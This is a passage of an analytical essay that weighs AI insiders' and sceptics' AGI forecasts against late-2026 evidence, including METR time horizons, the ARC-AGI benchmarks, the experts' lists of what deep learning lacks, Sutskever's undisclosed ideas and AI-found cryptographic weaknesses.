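METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. However, the tasks are largely software with checkable answers, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs.

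Mathematics moved faster still. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The AGI Society pointed out that an internal model stronger than Astra found the proof and that Astra helped check it. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. It also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. In November Claude, Anthropic's model, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the first computer-checked version ran to 17.4 million lines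 and that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and on any reading this has now happened, 59 years after his deadline.

In the same month, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on more ordinary tasks taken from its own work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff, and no model met that standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a November successor to the September model, and 82% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, though. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with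 their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

The same generation of models could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short at the daily work of a research group because proofs are easier to verify. A computer can check a proof, so an AI company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Nobody can check that way whether a report has picked out the right finding. Amodei had told Patel that his remaining doubt was about tasks nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he was "almost certain" there was a path to them. METR finds that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may close.

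This evidence also bears on a forecast from Anthropic that is easier to check than most other companies' forecasts. In a submission to the White House dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 and listed four properties such systems would have.

| Property | Where things stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intellectual ability at or above Nobel Prize level in most disciplines | Shown in mathematics. Much less clear in biology and engineering, and Epoch AI found weak research judgement |
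| Ability to use every interface open to a person doing digital work | Close. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, by the figures the AGI Society collected |
| Working alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks | Hours, and sometimes days, at METR's 50% success rate. Weeks not shown |
| Controlling laboratory equipment, robots and factory systems through digital connections | Open. The public tests above are all of work on a screen |

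As of early December, publicly known systems have some but not all of the four properties. The forecast has not yet failed, because the period Anthropic named runs into early 2027, and the company may have stronger systems than it sells.

Anthropic had also been firmer than its own chief executive. Its submission to the government credited the forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described his position in that essay as that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". The submission omitted that qualification. In January 2026 Amodei still gave one to two years as the short end of the range, which moves the earliest date to 2027, and he wrote that continued exponential progress was "not certain".

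### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the result to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (work on getting a model to do what its makers intend). Brockman ended his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that users could decide for themselves. He was less exact with Stratechery, saying that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

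Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI trained Astra on, and in the same post Huang promised 400,000 more of them, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). This was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot (2026). He made the first before Astra existed, citing the popularity of agent software such as OpenClaw. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

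OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, seems to have drawn a different conclusion. On the day of Huang's post, he called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. In the interview that Velikov summarises, he did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" even by 2028, though he thought systems could transform the world without reaching that level. Pachocki and Brockman probably know the same facts about these systems, and they differ mostly over how much the word "AGI" covers.

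The AGI Society, which runs the field's oldest conference, compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to household robots. It stated that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and it found that nobody had tried many of the proposed ones on Astra. Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, where it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The society also warned against crediting one system with the combined feats of several. The Navier–Stokes proof, which appeared within days of the announcements, is evidence about OpenAI's research but not directly about the model that Brockman and Huang were praising.

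Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* took the other side, arguing that Astra meets the lowest level of the consultancy's definition of AGI and that critics keep raising their requirements towards superintelligence. The complaint about critics is partly fair, because several of the ten tasks Marcus now asks for would be beyond almost any single person, and a test of human-level intelligence that most people would fail is too strict. But Forrester too judged Astra by a definition it wrote itself.

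### Were the insiders right?

The insiders have a much stronger case than the founders of AI or Lenat had. They said early on that networks trained on text would keep improving as they grew, and they published the curves. The models did keep improving for more than six years after the first scaling law. When a new method was necessary, it was usually a form of training that some of the insiders had already been working on. The improvement showed up on tests that outsiders designed and in proofs that anyone with a computer can check. Amodei says he gave the idea about even odds when he first saw the scaling in 2019, and by 2026 he was 90% sure of reaching his "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. It was sensible for his confidence to rise as the evidence came in.

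Astra also provided a small example of Sutton's lesson, which runs against Lenat's career-long bet on people writing down what machines needed to know. OpenAI's staff had spent much of 2026 writing careful instructions, called skills, to show their models the right way to do things inside the company. Brockman told Stratechery that a number of these skills now made Astra worse, because it found better approaches than the ones people had written down.

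Even so, a long run of improvement shows only that the known ingredients have been enough so far, not that they are enough for AGI. The loss curve doesn't show what loss would correspond to human-level ability. Amodei concedes that it is puzzling how much more text models need than people do, though he guesses that it won't matter. He thinks of pre-training as something between evolution and a lifetime of learning, so a fair comparison would count evolution's data too. Sutskever, who said in 2025 that something was still missing, thinks the same gap is a sign that a better way to learn exists. Both views are guesses, and both are consistent with the models' remaining weaknesses at judgement and at work that is hard to score.

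Altman's statement holds up well if AGI means a machine that beats most people at hard, well-defined intellectual tasks, because OpenAI built one within two years using methods it already had or was already developing. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, the statement is unproven, and results on tests like Epoch AI's would have to change to support it. Brockman, when asked about Astra's size and design, said OpenAI was not discussing Astra's internal details or architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether it needed an idea that OpenAI lacked in January 2025.

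## Lists of what deep learning lacks

Several well-known experts never accepted that scale would be enough. Since 2018 they have published lists of abilities that neural networks lack, and most have also named a method that would supply them. These are gap claims like Lenat's. Even when an ability is missing, neural networks may later gain it without the proposed method, or the method may be developed and fail to supply it.

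### Marcus's ten concerns

Gary Marcus (2018) wrote the longest list, setting out ten concerns about networks with many layers in *Deep Learning*. He argued that they need too much data, transfer poorly to new situations, have no natural way to represent hierarchy and struggle with inferences that a text leaves unstated. In his view, they also make little use of prior knowledge, can't tell cause from correlation and assume a stable world. It is hard to see how they reach their answers, those answers can't be fully trusted, and the networks are hard to engineer with. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compared the list to Dreyfus's survey of the 1960s.

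Marcus gave public evidence for much of this. One successor to DeepMind's game-playing program had learned the brick-breaking game Breakout, but failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly or put a wall in the middle of the screen. When two other researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus also made up the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21. Anyone who reads that definition can say at once whether a friend has one, but he said deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition.

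Two years later GPT-3 had learned, from predicting text, to read the definition of an invented word and use it sensibly in a sentence. Later models can also tell who is leaving in "John promised Mary to leave", an example Marcus used to show how much meaning depends on sentence structure. His complaint about data is partly right today, because a model can learn a new word from one sentence but only after training on vast amounts of text. His complaint about transparency remains valid, and in September 2026 he was still objecting that outsiders knew little about how Astra works.

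He was less successful at predicting when progress would slow. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and in March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Replying to Altman's January 2025 post, he said that many leading figures now accepted that scaling language models alone might be giving diminishing returns, as he had anticipated in 2022. This has some merit, since companies did turn to reinforcement learning on reasoning. But if he meant that progress would stop, he was wrong, because models improved enormously between 2022 and 2026.

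In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation. Symbolic programs use rules with variables, such as "the output is whatever *x* is", which apply to any *x*. Marcus liked to illustrate the need for variables with a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones. Every even number ends in 0, so the network never learns to end an answer in 1, and it fails on odd numbers. He admitted that variables alone explain nothing about learning, which is why he wanted a hybrid. He also predicted that within a few years many people would wonder why researchers had tried for so long to do deep learning without symbols.

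### Chollet's test

François Chollet, a Google engineer at the time, did something more useful for checking a gap claim. He built a public test of the missing ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's score is the average over many tasks of

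(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution the system already has when it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it gets while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how much a good solution differs from the simplest program that does best on the practice examples.

Chollet illustrated the last term with points on a line. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is "no" and 0.15 is "yes". The simplest rule that fits is "yes if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and the answer is "yes", the rule fails. A learner that stored both points and copied the answer of the nearer one would be right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from 0.15 and 0.65 from −0.75. This learner's program is longer, but it is better prepared for unexpected points.

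Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since they depend on the length of the shortest possible programs. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), approximates the idea with puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented miniature, with letters for colours:

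```
Example 1          Example 2          Now solve

. A .    . . .     . . .    . . .     A . .
. . . -> . . .     B . . -> . . .     A . B -> ?
. . .    . A .     . . .    B . .     . . .
```

In the first example the rule could be "turn the grid upside down", "move everything down two rows" or "everything falls to the bottom". Only the last rule also fits the second example, so in the answer the two As fill the lower two cells of the left column, and B is in the bottom right corner. Most people see this at once. Real puzzles use bigger grids and less obvious rules. Each has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little.

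Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach his ARC test. His framework pointed towards program synthesis, in which a machine writes a small new program for each task. By 2024 he was recommending that neural networks guide the search for that program, and he doubted that scaling language models would work.

### Three versions in seven years

For five years the results supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of his ARC benchmark in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although language models had improved at most other tasks. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, used no neural network and scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced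 the examples. He scored about 50% on a public set with this method, which was close to the one Chollet had recommended.

That same month, Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured the remark two years later. Six months after Chollet's remark, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

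Chollet called o3 a real advance and said it supported his view, because years of plain scaling had achieved little on the test. He was right that a new ingredient was necessary. He suspected that o3 searched for a program written in ordinary language, which would make it a version of his remedy, but OpenAI had published too little for anyone to confirm this. He was wrong to think that work on language models was holding the field back, because the new ingredient was a way of training language models.

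| Version | What is new | Early scores | Best scores by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | A new rule for each puzzle | GPT-3: 0% | 98.5% |
| 2 (March 2025) | Several known concepts to combine | GPT-4.5: 0%, o3: 1–2% | 95.8% |
| 3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | Every leading model below 1% | 81.2% in the standard set-up, 100% with the maker's own software |

The Decoder reported the early scores on version 2 and the scores on version 3. Most of the latest scores come from the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. AI systems beat each version faster than the last. People needed no special ability to solve any version, since each puzzle in version 2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

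Version 3 has a player explore a small game, work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win in as few moves as possible. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September Astra had reached the two scores mentioned above, 62.7% and 99.9%. Chollet has changed his mind more openly than most people who make gap claims. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he called progress twice as fast as he had expected and brought his AGI forecast forward.

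### Why Astra has two scores

The two scores come from running the same model with different software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models. This set-up gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second set-up, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

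In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, had attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score to the standard software. The software threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

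Astra's two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% with the adapter, so the adapter accounts for nearly all of the difference between the headline figures. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning.

Human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score is the better comparison with people. ARC Prize counters that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. The lower score is also useful because it measures how well a model performs without its usual memory. Neither score comes close to showing AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. Scores on version 3 depend on how many moves a player makes compared with the median person who finished the level. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay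 logs that the average human tester scored only 48%.

Aguilera Briones objects more broadly that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Astra's uneven results elsewhere support this. A system that had closed the gap Chollet described in 2019 should learn any job efficiently, but Astra is still much weaker at ordinary office work.

### Do the symbols vindicate Marcus?

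Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism and the second is its new length. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and uses symbolic models of the world. He had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. He had made a similar argument about tools in July 2025, saying that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 owed much of their improvement to running Python programs. He counted a model that uses a Python interpreter as a hybrid because the interpreter follows exact rules about symbols.

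Results from the 2026 ARC contest support him. ARC Prize bars internet access and limits the hardware, so entrants can't rent the strongest model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden version 2 puzzles and the winner reached 91.25%, while the best entry a year earlier had scored 24%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for version 2 and 76% on the one for version 3. On version 2, the system has a language model write programs, test them on the examples and revise them. On version 3, it records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out, without any training of the model on the test games.

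In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public version 2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, higher than either scored alone.

But Marcus had argued that engineers would have to add symbol manipulation to the networks. Astra developed its shorthand during training, and as far as outsiders know, nobody built variables into the model. ARC Prize's official set-ups for version 3 don't provide a code interpreter either, so the 99.9% score involved no outside symbolic program. Astra looks more like another possibility Marcus described in 2020, a neural network that carries out symbol manipulation itself. He was right that machines would need symbols to reason well, but it is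 much less clear that people had to supply them.

Marcus added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes a way to test this on the first version of ARC, by checking whether a model that has found a puzzle's rule can also use it in closely related puzzles. Marcus also said that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks he and Brundage had set.

### LeCun's world models

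Yann LeCun, who helped develop backpropagation and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought machines lacked an understanding of the physical world. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes this down. Within about a year, models were correctly answering that the object would move. Like Lenat, LeCun had wrongly assumed that a machine can't learn from text what the text doesn't state.

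His position paper that June, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, makes a better argument. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than any machine needs. LeCun attributed this to a world model, an internal model of how things behave that people learn mostly by watching. A machine with one could plan as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
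2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states these actions would lead to.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states, with lower scores for better ones.
5. The actor changes the sequence until the cost is low, carries out the first action and starts again.

The hard part is training the world model. The obvious method is to predict the next frames of a video pixel by pixel, but nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a model that tries wastes its effort on details that don't matter. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a clip *x* into a short list of numbers, s<sub>x</sub>, and another does the same for what happens next, giving s<sub>y</sub>. A predictor *P* then guesses the second list from the first, and training reduces the error:

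E = ‖s<sub>y</sub> − P(s<sub>x</sub>, z)‖²

The extra variable *z* stands for whatever the first clip does not determine, such as whether a car at a fork will turn left or right. The networks can omit the leaves from their lists.

The two networks can also learn to turn every clip into the same list, in which case the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. LeCun therefore favoured adding penalties for numbers that hardly vary between clips and for pairs of numbers that carry the same information. He also proposed stacking JEPAs, so that lower ones predict the next moment in detail and higher ones predict further ahead in broader terms. A machine could then plan a journey before planning each turn of the wheel.

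In 2025 Meta tested part of this with V-JEPA 2, a model it trained on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Using the model, robot arms in laboratories that were not in the training data picked up and moved unfamiliar objects with a success rate of 65% to 80%. The experiment shows that the method works for simple tasks, though not that it is necessary. LeCun left Meta around the end of that year to start a company based on these ideas.

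A fair test of LeCun's claim would train two models on the same video with the same computing power, a JEPA and a model that predicts pixels or tokens, and then give both a few hours to learn a new physical skill. The claim would gain strong support if the JEPA did clearly better and the other model did not catch up as both grew. If a robot run by an ordinary language model learned to drive in 20 hours, LeCun would be wrong about what was missing. Nobody seems to have published either result. Astra's models of the ARC games provide little evidence about the claim, because those games have none of the messy detail of a real street.

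### Learning after training

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has changed his list as the systems improved. In January 2025 he said that the models lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and were strong at some things but surprisingly weak at others. He also wanted a system that could invent its own scientific conjectures, and asked whether a machine that could play Go like a champion could also invent the game. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026 he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. He no longer listed reasoning, which was reasonable because models trained to reason had done very well at mathematics in the meantime.

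Hassabis's lists are less informative than LeCun's because he seldom says which method would fill each gap, so nobody can tell whether he knows how. Researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s, which is a reason not to assume that naming the problem brings a solution closer. Yet in January 2025 Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, or 2028 to 2030. In October 2026 he said two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029 and falls within the same range. His forecast has held steady so far, unlike Lenat's, which kept moving later.

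In 2026, Richard Sutton estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. That figure can't be tested because intelligence has no agreed unit, but his reasons can be. He and Javed, his former student, argue that because the world is far more complex than any machine, a machine's knowledge will always be a rough approximation that needs constant updating. Today's models learn during training and then stop. Sutton considers continual updating part of learning itself, saying that "all learning is continual".

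Ordinary networks also gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, if training never stops. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in which a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two others, and so on through 2,000 pairs. In an early version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the last, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

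Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to the usual method. The program keeps a running score of how useful each hidden neuron is, based on the size of its output and of its outgoing weights. Every so often it resets one of the least useful neurons, giving it random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new neuron doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those weights. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn.

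Sutton goes further and says that the same ideas can cure catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. He calls it "totally curable". The picture experiment does not show this, because each network had to do well only on the pair it was learning at the time. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters (weights) that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, which is about what a human brain uses, while a single AI training chip can draw 700 watts.

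Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against Sutton's view. Keeping its reasoning and notes was enough for the model to learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, with no change to its weights. But each game is short, and a job that takes months to master would be a better test. If a fixed model with good notes stops improving after a few weeks while a continual learner of the same size keeps getting better, Sutton is right that continual learning is a missing ingredient. If the fixed model keeps up, AGI doesn't need continual learning in his sense, even if it is natural for animals.

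### How the lists have fared

| Missing ability | Who named it | Remedy named | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a concept from its definition | Marcus, 2018 | Adding symbol manipulation | Closed another way, by training on far more text |
| Handling nested sentences | Marcus, 2018 | Adding symbol manipulation | Closed another way, by transformers and more text |
| Trustworthy answers and visible reasons | Marcus, 2018 | Adding symbol manipulation | Open |
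| Finding a new rule from a few examples | Chollet, 2019 | Program search guided by a network | Closed for puzzles, partly by the named remedy |
| A model of the physical world learned by watching | LeCun, 2022 | JEPA | Open, with early results in robots |
| Reasoning | Hassabis, 2025 | None in particular | Closed for problems with checkable answers, by reinforcement learning |
| Long-term memory | Hassabis, 2025 | None in particular | Open, though notes and summaries often stand in for it |
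| Long-term planning | Hassabis, 2025 and 2026 | None in particular | Closed for hours and sometimes days, open beyond that |
| Consistency across tasks | Hassabis, 2025 and 2026 | None in particular | Open |
| Inventing new theories | Hassabis, 2025 | None in particular | Open |
| Learning that never stops | Sutton, 2026, and Hassabis, 2026 | Continual backpropagation (Sutton) | Open |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Someone who counts every use of Python as a hybrid system would give Marcus more credit, and someone who counts the recent mathematical proofs as invention might say that deep learning no longer lacks it. But the proofs settled questions that people had already asked, and ARC Prize is building a fourth version of its test around what its organisers call the invention gap.

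All the closed items were real weaknesses when the experts named them, but the experts did much worse at proposing remedies. Language models trained on text and then by reinforcement learning closed each of these gaps, and only Chollet's remedy deserves even partial credit. The rows that remain open count less against LeCun and Sutton than they seem to, because companies have spent far less on their methods than on language models, and their remedies remain untested at scale.

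### A survey of the field

These doubts were widespread. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics and a fifth in corporate research. Most respondents (76%) thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

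The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field. Most academics can't afford to train large models, which gives them a reason to hope that new ideas matter more than money. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. OpenAI and DeepSeek had already shown that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, so someone who counted it as a current approach was making a much bolder prediction than someone who thought only of bigger models trained on more text.

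The survey also recorded no probabilities that anyone could score, and it did not list what was missing. A respondent who expected one small addition to be enough could give the same answer as one who wanted to start over. AAAI does not appear to have repeated the question since Astra's release, so nobody knows how many of the 76% have changed their minds as Chollet did.

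## Claims that rest on undisclosed knowledge

Marcus, Chollet, LeCun and Sutton all published their proposed remedies, so other researchers could build and test them. Sutskever has also said that something is missing, but he has kept his remedy to himself. Outsiders can't examine the idea, so they have to judge him and his circumstances instead.

### What Sutskever told Patel

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem with current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said companies train models on every contest problem they can find, and he compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He and Patel both expected another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does very well, to have the better career.

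Patel asked what people have that models lack. Sutskever's fullest answer was about the value function, the part of a learning system that estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but simple reinforcement learning scores only the finished answer, so a model may take thousands of steps before it learns anything. Sutskever suspected that emotions serve as a value function in people. He recalled reading about a man who could no longer feel emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

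When Patel asked how researchers should rethink training, Sutskever replied that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and that this was one of them. He thought it could probably be done, because people show that it is possible, but said that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which could be an obstacle. The value function can't be the undisclosed idea, because Sutskever also said that it only saves time and that training could achieve the same things without it.

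Elsewhere in the interview he claimed less than this refusal suggests. He said that SSI, his company, was investigating "some ideas that I think are promising" to find out whether they really are, and that "we don't know how to build" the kind of system he wants. Yet in July 2025 he had written to SSI's staff and investors that "we know what to do", in a message the company posted in its *Updates* (2025). The two statements are consistent if he meant only that SSI knew which experiments to run, but an investor could easily have read more into the message.

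He didn't explain the circumstances that kept him quiet, but the obvious reason is that a competitor who heard a good idea could try it quickly. He told Patel that there were now more AI companies than ideas, and that testing an idea takes little computing power. No experiment in the 2017 transformer paper, for example, used more than 64 graphics chips.

Critics complained that Sutskever predicted a system able to learn as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and talked at length about how it would change the world, but gave no engineering reason to expect it. They asked why the range was not 5 to 20 months, or 50 to 200 years. The question is fair, because he described no steps that would take that long. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a critical summary from the day of release, noted that little was known about SSI beyond the $3 billion it had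 raised. Other coverage concentrated on scaling. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics* placed him among the researchers who doubted current methods. According to The Decoder (2025), he then clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

### What SSI has shown since

NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in SSI after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Sutskever said in the same announcement that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. The forecasting company FutureSearch put NVIDIA's investment at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at about $8 billion, for a staff of roughly 50.

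In August, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that he had just got access to a new model, which he did not name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) linked his hint to SSI because Casado's firm is an investor in SSI. It also reported that a fund manager, Gavin Baker, had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month.

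According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), SSI had still released no model, product or paper by 25 November, 29 months after its founding. In August, FutureSearch had given SSI a 38% chance of showing the public anything before 2027, which it later cut to 3%. It thought there was a 40% chance that SSI would show nothing before the end of 2028. The silence is only weak evidence against Sutskever, because SSI said from the start that it would not release products along the way. The rumours are better evidence of how far outsiders should trust hints from people near the company. Casado may have meant another company's model, but Baker's claim, which named SSI and gave a date, was wrong.

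### Two secrets that were real

OpenAI once kept an important ingredient secret for months. In November 2023, just after its board dismissed Altman and took him back, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. An anonymous source said the project, called Q*, could solve some mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren, and that this had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak".

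In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now code-named Strawberry and was about reasoning. In September OpenAI released o1, so the rumour had been right that a real ingredient existed. But outsiders had learned almost nothing about the method. Many guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, an old form of reinforcement learning, with the search algorithm A*. DeepSeek's researchers later reported little success with a form of tree search. OpenAI never published its own method, so outsiders can't say exactly how wrong the guesses were.

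The Q* rumour was more credible than most because the people who leaked it were not using it to raise money for OpenAI, and because Altman probably wouldn't have called it a leak if there had been nothing to leak. It also bears on Sutskever's case. Nvidia and SSI say he led the research behind o1, so he seems to have been right about a secret before, but they say this in a press release meant to promote him.

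The second case is the cryptographic findings of December 2026. On 2 December three American federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

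Outsiders nevertheless had good reasons to believe them. The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Both companies were also moving their own systems to newer encryption, based on different mathematics, by mid-2027 instead of several years later. Anthropic had also published earlier results in the subject. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. It had also described a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

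The confirmation left the size of the problem unclear. The National Security Agency's own notice called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but the three federal bodies together saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, written before the companies spoke, told readers to upgrade their cryptography and put off a full assessment until the situation was clearer. The advice was sensible because the upgrade was worth making even if the threat proved small.

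People remember these two secrets partly because they became public. Companies seldom announce that they have given up on a promising secret, so nobody knows what share of such secrets prove useful.

### What a bare claim can tell an outsider

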